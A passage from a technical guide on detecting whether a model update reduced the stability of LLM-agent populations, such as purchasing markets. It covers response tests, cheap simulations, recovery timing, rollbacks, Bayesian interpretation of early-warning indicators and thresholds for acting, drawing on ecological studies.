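For a choice between two opinions, the analyst shows each version a range of majorities and fits the majority force β. Testing only one majority is not enough. At a 60:40 split, an agent with β = 0.8 joins the majority 58% of the time and an agent with β = 1.2 joins it 62%, but an even split is stable in the first case and unstable in the second. Baumann and Starnini sent 200 queries for each situation they measured. This gives a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to separate 58% from 62%. Testing eight majorities, from 60:40 to 90:10 in each direction,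 with 200 queries each reduces the standard error of β to about 0.06.

Large majorities add precision only if the response keeps the same shape throughout. Itkin found that models always joined a 75:25 majority in groups of any size, even when their response to slim majorities weakened in larger groups. A test without slim majorities would not have detected that weakening.

The labels given to the options also affect the results. De Marzo and colleagues found that swapping labels at random could not cancel agents' preference for "yes" over "no". The resulting curve no longer fitted the equation, and agents did not reliably join even a unanimous majority. In a real population, such a preference is part of the behaviour, so it is better to keep the original labels and fit the bias h together with β.

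The prediction uses no market data, so it is an independent check on the regression's estimate of g, the jump in φ. If the prediction and the estimate are both about 0.3, the update is enough to explain the jump. If the prediction is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.3, either something else also changed or the prompts left out something the agents respond to.

A direct test is likely to leave out the agents' history. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction than it did at the start. They also point out that changing the prompt's wording or adding a tool means testing a different agent. Itkin found that past interactions carried 47% as much weight as the current one in shaping DeepSeek agents' attitudes. The analyst can account for history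 by using real conversation histories from the logs and changing only the latest average.

### Simulating a large population cheaply

After measuring the probability of each response, the analyst can simulate thousands of agents on a laptop by replacing each agent with a random draw from those probabilities.

Baumann and Starnini tested the low-compute version against full simulations in which a language model made every decision. They used four posts, three kinds of network and 1,000 agents, with 100 runs for each starting share of agents who had already shared the post. The low-compute version closely matched the full simulations, including in the starting share needed for a post to reach at least half the agents. Two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

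They say this agreement is to be expected, because their agents had no memory and saw only how many contacts had shared the post. The match therefore doesn't show that the method works for agents with long memories or detailed personas. Covering every number of contacts also took about two million queries per post. When they instead gave all agents one average response, the predicted final reach changed by 17 to 38 percentage points on average in networks with a few highly connected agents. Errors in the measured response matter most near a tipping point, where the analyst most needs the prediction.

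Itkin's copies are simpler, with between two and twelve parameters. For EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide how much households work and spend, 3,000 decisions from a DeepSeek model cost $0.44. These are some of the comparisons with published simulations:

| Simulation | Quantity | Published result | Cheap copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent | Correlation of unemployment with inflation | −0.62 | −0.67 |
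| Smallville, a town of 25 agents | Agents who hear about a party | 13 | 11.4 |
| Smallville | Agents who attend | 5 | 4.5 |
| LLMTraveler, a commuting game | Average travel time compared with equilibrium | Mostly within 10% | 4.7% above |

The match is looser than the table suggests. Itkin did not have Smallville's network of acquaintances, and with other plausible networks, between 7 and 19 agents heard about the party. In EconAgent, related models given the same prompt produced correlations of −0.78 and −0.84. But an analyst comparing two versions needs results that are sensitive to the model.

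Before relying on an aggregate statistic, the analyst should check that it depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent's published correlation between unemployment and output is −0.92, but households that decided whether to work by tossing a coin gave −1.00, so no model update could show up clearly in that figure.

The simulation's accuracy also depends on the market around the agents and on what each agent sees. Itkin copied traders from a simulated stock market called TwinMarket, and the copies' returns had none of the extreme swings reported in the original until Itkin made trades move the price more strongly. Questioning the traders would not have revealed that setting. The error of a simple copy shrinks as the population grows if every agent sees the same average, but part of it remains at any population size if separate communities see different averages.

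If the old version is gone but its logs remain, the analyst can use them to estimate its responses, as El and colleagues did with opinion changes. Their equation used the agents' initial opinions to predict individual opinions over the next eight rounds, with a balanced accuracy of 61% to 77%. It was better at predicting the share of communities with each outcome, such as consensus or a lasting split, with errors of about 3 percentage points for maths problems and 5 for political statements. It is therefore best to compare versions over many simulated runs.

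### Timing the return from a disturbance

A response test examines one agent at a time, so it misses the effects of interaction. To include them, the analyst can run a test population on each version, push its average away from the resting level, and time the return. If half the push remains after one hour, φ is 0.5. If half remains after three hours, φ is 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79.

Van de Leemput, Dakos and colleagues say in *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances as an Indicator* (2017) that measuring recovery directly is the most reliable way to identify critical slowing down. Variance and autocorrelation are less reliable because changes in the background disturbances can alter them even when recovery has not slowed.

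One push is rarely enough. For the purchasing agents, a push of 2 units leaves 1 unit after an hour, but the hourly noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. Estimating φ from the first hour with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 75 pushes. Running two copies of the population with identical news and pushing only one of them is better. If shared news accounts for 0.70 of the 0.75 hourly noise variance, as in the earlier example, the difference between the copies is much less noisy, and ten pushes are enough for the same standard error.

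*Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known laboratory test of this kind. The researchers grew yeast in sucrose, which the cells break down cooperatively, so very sparse populations die out. Each day they moved a small fraction of the cells into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one cell in 750, so a higher factor meant a higher death rate. They started populations at many densities to find the resting level and the level below which the yeast died out. These two levels moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, as they do before a fold, and every population collapsed at factors above 1,600.

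They then followed at least 46 populations at each dilution factor for five days. Above a factor of 1,200, the autocorrelation time rose from less than two days to more than a week. In theory, this is the time a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its original size. For daily readings, the increase means that φ rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. The standard deviation more than doubled. Return times fitted directly also increased clearly, so the direct and indirect measurements agreed. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues also found slower recovery near a threshold in cyanobacteria, in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*.

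Larger disturbances can also help estimate the point at which a population will collapse. In *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018) started yeast populations well below their resting level at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300. They measured the recovery rate at each density and extrapolated to the dilution factor at which it would reach zero. This predicted collapse at 1,582, compared with about 1,505 from an equation they had fitted to the whole range of experiments. The forecast was only 5% too high, but an error in that direction is dangerous because a population could collapse before reaching the predicted dilution factor.

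In the fold equation, a population displaced by y towards the edge initially returns at a relative rate of 2√r − y. With r = 0.25, a push of 0.2 gives a rate of 0.8 and a push of 0.4 gives 0.6. A straight line through these points reaches zero at a push of 1, the distance to the edge. Testing two sizes of push can therefore reveal an update that squeezes and flattens a valley without changing the warning indicators. In the earlier example, the population recovered from tiny disturbances at a rate of 6 in both valleys. After a push of 0.3 towards the edge, it would initially return at a rate of 5.1 in the original valley but 3.5 in the altered one.

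The first reading after a push can be misleading when agents have memory. In the earlier case, the purchasing agents respond to the average gap over the last two hours. After a one-hour push of 1 unit, the deviation falls to 0.25, which looks like very fast recovery. An hour later it rises to 0.31 because the agents are still responding to the push, and its long-run decline is much slower than the first reading suggests. *Memory reshapes stability landscapes* (2026) likewise reports smaller deviations but slower recovery in an equation with memory. The analyst should therefore record the whole return, not just the time to the halfway point.

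The pushes also need to be far enough apart for the system to recover between them. At φ = 0.5, less than 2% of a push's effect remains after six hours, but at φ = 0.9, it takes 38 hours to fall that far. *Resilience* (2026) warns that a slowly recovering system may not withstand a second disturbance before it has recovered from the first. Spacing the pushes to suit the faster version could make the slower one look less stable than it is, or tip it into a different state.

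### Restoring the old version

The most direct way to test whether an update caused a change is to restore the old version. The analyst should judge the result with a regression that includes a step at the restoration date, because a 200-hour rolling window will still contain data from the newer version for more than a week afterward.

| After restoring the old version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
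| φ returns to its old value at once | The update changed φ |
| φ returns over several days | Agents' memories or inventories carried the change |
| The average stays near its new level | The population settled in another resting state |
| φ does not change | Memories still carry the change, or the update was not the cause |

If φ returns to its earlier level as soon as the analyst rolls back the update, that is strong evidence that the update caused the change, especially if φ jumps again when the analyst reinstates it. Any other cause would have to start and stop on the same days as the update.

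No return is harder to interpret. Take the earlier example of agents with a bias of 0.2, which swung to the other opinion when an update lowered the majority force β from 2 to 1.5. Restoring β = 2 does not bring the population back:

| Stage | β | Agents holding the opinion they are biased against | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 94% | 0.53 |
| After the update | 1.5 | 3% | 0.81 |
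| After restoring the old version | 2 | 1% | 0.93 |

The update caused the swing, but neither the opinion nor the recovery rate returned to its earlier value. Ecologists call this dependence on a system's history hysteresis, and *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* demonstrates it in cyanobacteria under light stress.

To find out why a population has not returned to its old resting level, the analyst can run the old version of the model in two fresh test populations. Both start with empty memories, one at the old level and the other at the new level. If each stays where it started, there are two resting states. If both return to the old level and recover quickly, the live agents' memories are the likely cause. If even the population that started at the old level recovers slowly, the old version does not explain the earlier fast recovery, and something outside the model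 has probably changed.

A normal average can also hide lasting effects. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied agent populations under pressure from hostile agents. The population averages returned to their forecast range once the pressure ended, but individual agents had not fully recovered. Any agents that still carry the change may respond differently to a later disturbance.

Restoring the old version can also reveal a loss of stability that an update had hidden. In the earlier example of a cancelled drift, φ was 0.775 just before the update and back at 0.70 by hour 3,000. Restoring the old version at that point would raise φ to 0.85, because the drift had continued for another 1,500 hours. The 0.075 increase over the value just before the update measures that further drift, but the test also brings the population closer to the threshold, so a rollback is not automatically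 safe.

Restoring the old version in only part of the system is usually better, but the choice of part matters. If half the agents in a single market switch back, φ falls only from 0.80 to 0.65, and detecting this takes about 330 hours on each side instead of 97. The agents that keep the new version see the others' changed offers, so they are not a clean comparison group. With 50 separate markets, the analyst can choose 25 at random and restore the old version throughout each of them. One day of hourly readings would then show a gap of about six standard errors, provided the markets do not share news. Comparison with the other 25 markets also guards against mistaking the natural fading of a chance high reading for an effect of the rollback.

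### When a clean test is not possible

The old version may no longer be available, since providers retire snapshots. Analysts can prepare for this by running the response test on every version while it is in service and storing the answers. Copies that take little compute to run can be fitted to those answers and stand in for the old agents later, but only in situations that the test covered. Even if the snapshot still exists, the analyst also has to restore the old system prompt, filters and tools, or the test won't compare the systems that were actually in use.

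After a provider-wide update, every market may be running the new version, and the agents' owners may be unable to switch back. Markets that use another provider's model can show whether something else happened at the same time, but their agents may respond differently to the same events. If the API still offers the old snapshot, an isolated test population running it is a closer comparison.

Test populations are usually smaller than real ones, so they are noisier. With 100 purchasing agents instead of 1,000, the paired test needs about 100 pushes instead of ten. A small population can also be stable when a large one is not, or the reverse, because the strength of feedback often depends on group size. A response prompt can describe a group of any size, so the analyst can measure responses at the real size and simulate the full population with copies that take little compute.

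Simulations can easily miss rare collapses. If none of 50 runs collapses, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend moving in stages from simulations to an isolated but realistic test, then a limited pilot, and finally a monitored full release. They also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, using a larger factor when the simulation is less well validated.

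Disturbing the live population is the riskiest test. Dai and colleagues exposed yeast populations to salt for a day at several dilution factors. Populations far from the threshold recovered, but the same shock wiped out those closer to it. In the fold equation, a push of 0.5 towards the edge covers half the distance when r = 0.25, but goes past the edge when r = 0.04. No standard size of push is therefore safe when an analyst suspects that a population is fragile.

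Disturbing only a small part of the system reduces the risk but does not remove it. Van de Leemput and colleagues simulated a harvested resource, such as grazed vegetation, and cleared it completely from 1% or 5% of the landscape. Recovery slowed as the landscape approached its threshold. But where the resource spread slowly, clearing even 1% could make the whole landscape collapse before it reached the threshold. In landscapes made of separate patches, a cleared patch sometimes neither recovered nor affected the rest. Disturbing one of several linked purchasing markets could have any of these outcomes, so the analyst should try it on a simulated copy first and decide in advance when to stop.

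## Weighing the explanations and reporting a verdict

The analyst may have results from a regression, a response test and perhaps a partial rollback, and these may disagree. The weight a rising indicator deserves depends on how often such rises come before a real change. Ecologists have checked this outside the laboratory, and their results are discouraging.

### How often the indicators are right

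*Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?* (Burthe, Henrys and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the broadest tests of these indicators. The researchers used 126 abundance records, averaging 39 years in length, for 55 kinds of organism in British lakes and the North Sea, from plankton to seabirds. They marked a turning point wherever the smoothed trend switched between rising, falling and flat, and a warning wherever a significant rise in an indicator began or ended. They counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

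| | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 170 | 152 |
| Warning, then a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Warning, no turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point, no warning | 38% | 40% |

Only about 15% of the variance warnings and 21% of the autocorrelation warnings were followed by a turning point, and more than three quarters of the turning points had no warning. Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were closer together in time than random dates would be. Two of the 35 series with turning points showed a closer link, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

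This was a harsh test because it counted even a population that merely stopped growing as a turning point, and the indicators were never meant to predict every such change. The researchers also interpolated 85 of the records to fill uneven gaps, which can distort both indicators. The result is therefore a poor guide to how the indicators perform before a true collapse, but a fair guide to how often they rise for other reasons.

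*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studies actual collapses, using temperature records taken every 20 minutes from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy between August and November 2018. All five hives treated against a parasitic mite survived, while four of the five untreated hives collapsed. The researchers measured how steadily each indicator rose, then calculated the AUC, here the probability that a collapsing hive scores higher than a surviving one.

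| Indicator | Daily averages | 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With only ten hives, a useless indicator would score between about 0.3 and 0.7 two times out of three, so none of these figures differs reliably from guessing, but they don't rule out a modestly useful indicator either. The same paper's simulations are more informative. Simulated colonies slowed down before collapsing, but the trend took about 1,600 days of data to become significant, and one year of data was never enough. In the real 20-minute records, some of the sharpest shifts in variance and autocorrelation coincided with work on the sensors, so here too a measurement change could be mistaken for a biological one.

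Financial markets are more like the purchasing agents. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that variability rose before every known crash, but that no crash followed seven other strong rises. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals even though they have no critical transition.

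### The prosecutor's fallacy

The indicators can look much better than this when researchers test them on historical examples chosen because the system collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a known error in court. Suppose one person in a million matches a witness's description. The fallacy is to report that a suspect who matches has a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. In a city of five million, about five people match, so a match alone leaves an 80% chance that the suspect is innocent.

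To measure the effect, they simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held every parameter constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, but 266 of the populations still collapsed by chance. (The paper gives the number of runs as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another.) They computed both indicators over the period just before each collapse. The indicators tended to rise more in these populations than in the full set of runs, even though every run used the same equation and parameters.

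A population that collapses by chance has to move away from its resting level quickly, through an unusual run of losses, because the pull back to rest is still strong. That run raises the autocorrelation and variance of any window that contains it. These cases are not successful warnings, even though the populations did collapse, because most populations in the same position when the indicators started to rise would have recovered.

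Boettiger and Hastings also fitted an equation for a system approaching a fold, and none of the 266 fits showed the system approaching one. They caution that the bias may still affect this method. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a fitted equation, such as the step regression, to a rising line on a dashboard.

An analyst who examines only the weeks around updates can't tell whether instability is more common after an update. Suppose the purchasing agents' autocorrelation rose in the fortnight after 12 of 20 updates. If it also rose in 12 of 20 fortnights without an update, these counts show no link between updates and rises. A review of past collapses has a similar problem if it lists the update before each collapse but omits the updates after which nothing happened. The analyst needs all four counts: rises and no rises, with and without an update.

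### From an alarm to a probability

Bayes' theorem turns such counts into the probability that a population is approaching a threshold, given an alarm. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 populations have just had an update, and 20 of them (2%) are also approaching a threshold. The other 980 updates are harmless. A rolling-window alarm occurs in 70% of the approaches and 50% of the harmless cases, which makes 14 true alarms and 490 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of an approach only from 2% to about 3% (14/504).

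Now suppose the evidence is an alarm that survives the step regression, which happens in 40% of approaches and 5% of harmless cases. There are 8 true alarms and 49 false ones, and the probability rises to 8/57, or 14%. The stricter test has a price, because it misses 12 of the 20 approaches. The answer also depends heavily on the starting probability, called the prior:

| Prior | After any alarm | After an alarm that survives | If no alarm survives |
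|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 3% | 14% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 13% | 47% | 7% |

The last column shows how little reassurance a negative result gives when the test misses most approaches.

Rietkerk and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simulations, past cases and expert judgement, and stating it openly. In an example using a simple equation for the Atlantic circulation, they assumed a statistically significant upward trend, with a Kendall's τ of 0.3. A trend of that size was about five times as likely in the version without a tipping point as in the version approaching one. With prior odds of one to two that a tipping point was approaching, the trend lowered the probability to 9%. A significant rise can therefore be evidence against an approaching tipping point, if a real approach would usually produce a different trend.

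They also warn that leaving out an explanation makes the others seem more probable than they are. The example above omits updates that lower stability once, with no further decline. If 100 of the 980 updates did this, and 70% of those raised an alarm, the alarms would come from 14 approaches, 70 one-off losses and 440 harmless cases. An alarm would then be five times as likely to come from a one-off loss as from an approach.

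The analyst can combine further evidence by multiplication only if it is independent. The first alarm and the step regression use the same hours of data, so the analyst can't count both. Separate markets that run on another provider's model are a better source. If those markets also slow down in 50% of approaches to a loss of stability and in 10% of other cases, seeing them slow raises the probability of an approach from 14% to 45%.

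Requiring an alarm to persist is another way to make a test stricter. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* tried this on simulated cod stocks, where the signal was an early sign of recovery from overfishing. Signals in two or more consecutive years appeared in up to 83% of the recovering stocks and 7% of the others, though they came later than single signals. The rule is less effective at ruling out updates, because a jump in level can keep the autocorrelation above the alarm threshold for days, long enough to pass a test that requires many consecutive hourly readings.

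### The update as a standing excuse

Dismissing a real warning is as easy as announcing a false one, because some provider has nearly always updated a model recently. Suppose the purchasing agents run on models from three providers, each of which updates its model every 60 days, at times unrelated to the others. Each provider has a 50% chance of updating within any 30-day window. The chance that none of the three does is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the window contains at least one update 87.5% of the time.

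| Period before the rise | Chance that it contains an update |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 87.5% |
| 7 days | 31% |
| 1 day | 5% |

An analyst who blamed an update for every rise that followed one within 30 days would dismiss seven out of eight real warnings. With the invented rates above, 100 approaches would produce 70 alarms, and the analyst would accept only about nine. Finding an update in the previous 30 days raises the odds that an update is to blame by a factor of only 1.14, whereas finding one in the previous day raises them by a factor of 20. But an analyst using a 200-hour rolling window can rarely date the start of a rise to the nearest day.

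The analyst should therefore accept an update as the explanation only if its predicted effect matches the size and duration of the rise in autocorrelation. For example, if the autocorrelation is still 0.70 after a level jump has left the rolling window, the jump no longer explains it. An analyst who then attributes the rise to a newer update needs a separate prediction for that update. The analyst can also check the windows that contain no update, which are about 64% of all 200-hour windows when there are three providers. An approach to instability that continues through several updates should be visible in those windows.

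Small losses of stability can also add up, even when each one looks harmless. Suppose six successive updates each raise φ by 0.04, from 0.70 to 0.94. Detecting any one of these increases would take months of data, and an analyst who compared each version only with the one before might find no problem with any of the six. Yet the time a deviation takes to halve would grow from about two hours to 11. Also comparing each new version with a fixed early baseline would reveal the total increase.

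### A form for the verdict

A written verdict should state what the analyst found, what remains unknown, and when to check again. Five entries cover this, followed by the verdict itself. The form below is for an invented case in which all the purchasing agents use one provider. The rolling autocorrelation peaked at 0.77 four days after an update, then settled near 0.62.

| Entry | Purchasing agents, 400 hours after the update |
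|---|---|
| What changed and when | The provider moved all agents to a new version on 3 March, between 09:00 and 11:00. The changelog and hourly probes agree, and the list of dates, fixed beforehand, has no other change in the 1,400 hours of data. The average offer fell by 2. Noise and reading errors stayed about the same. |
| Stability before and after | φ was 0.50 before (standard error 0.03) and 0.62 after (0.04). A deviation takes nearly 1.5 hours to halve, up from 1. |
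| Trend within each stretch | φ rose by 0.02 in the 1,000 hours before (standard error 0.09) and by 0.05 in the 400 hours after (0.14). |
| What the data could not have detected | A steady rise in φ of less than about 0.4 since the update. |
| What would change the verdict | Equal feedback weights in a response test of the two versions would clear the update of causing the slowdown. A φ above 0.75 in hours 800 to 1,000, or slowing in markets on another provider's model, would point to a continuing approach. |
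| Verdict | The level jump explains most of the alarm. The update probably also slowed recovery somewhat. There is no sign of a continuing approach, but the record is too short to rule one out. |

The second and third entries separate the level of stability from its trend. Here, φ rose by 2.5 standard errors at the update, and the later trend was well within one standard error of zero.

The fourth entry is included because a lack of warning signs doesn't rule out danger. An estimated rise of 0.05 fits a true rise of 0.1 and no rise equally well, so the data give no reason to lower a 2% prior for a drift of that speed. Such a drift would bring φ to 1 in about eight more weeks. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) shows how easily a fast approach to collapse can be missed. In its simulations of an overharvested resource, both indicators rose significantly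 in every run when harvesting pressure increased slowly. When the pressure increased eight times as fast, the share of runs with a significant rise fell to between 60% and 68%, partly because the system collapsed after fewer readings.

The fifth entry is a commitment the analyst makes before the new data arrive. It needs a date as well as an observation, or the review may never happen. Hour 1,000 is a sensible time to repeat the analysis, because by then the smallest rise the data could reliably detect will have fallen from about 0.4 to 0.24.

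### When to act

The probability of an approach does not settle what to do about it. Let p be that probability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed approach. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p exceeds

F/(F + M)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this formula for computer security alerts. With a missed attack counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The purchasing agents' 14% is high enough to justify action, while the 3% is too low. If a miss were fifty times as bad, the threshold would be about 2%, and the prior alone would reach it. The precautions should then be permanent, since waiting for an alarm would gain nothing.

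In *Measuring and Controlling Bias for Some Bayesian Inferences*, the prosecutor's evidence is a DNA trait that many people share, which is too weak to convict someone. The same probabilities would justify a quarantine if they described a positive test for a deadly infectious disease. Engineers face a similar choice when deciding whether to close a bridge. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) recommends acting while the risk of failure is still fairly low, because a collapse usually costs far more than disrupted traffic, but it presents its threshold as valid only for the costs it assumed.

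Different actions also have different thresholds. Suppose a collapse of the purchasing market would cost 100 units, and the analyst pays for an action whether or not the danger is real. The action is then worthwhile when p exceeds its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. With invented costs:

| Action | Cost | Share of collapses prevented | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask owners to switch off price matching | 1 | 25% | 4% |
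| Restore the old version in half the markets | 4 | 50% | 8% |
| Suspend trading | 30 | 100% | 30% |

At 14%, either of the first two actions is better than doing nothing, but suspending trading is not. At 3%, none of these actions is better than doing nothing, but a response test that takes little effort may still be worth running. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* likewise recommends treating these signals as reasons to investigate rather than definite predictions.

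Du Plessis and colleagues note that acting or not acting affects different groups differently. The provider bears the losses from a rollback, while the agents' owners bear those from a collapse, so a provider that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for acting too high for the owners. They also cite evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies, which matters if preventing a collapse requires hundreds of owners to change their settings together. False alarms can also do harm later, since owners who have sat through several may ignore the next one. Rietkerk and colleagues raise the same concern about climate warnings that do not come true.

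Reporting no alarm can also be risky. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, Diekert, Heyen and colleagues analyse a warning system that sends a signal once an indicator passes a trigger value. They show that people who receive no signal may take more risks because they conclude that the threshold is further away. If owners of purchasing agents hear only that there is no alarm, they might switch on more price matching. The analyst should therefore tell them in the same message how large a loss of stability could have gone undetected in the data.
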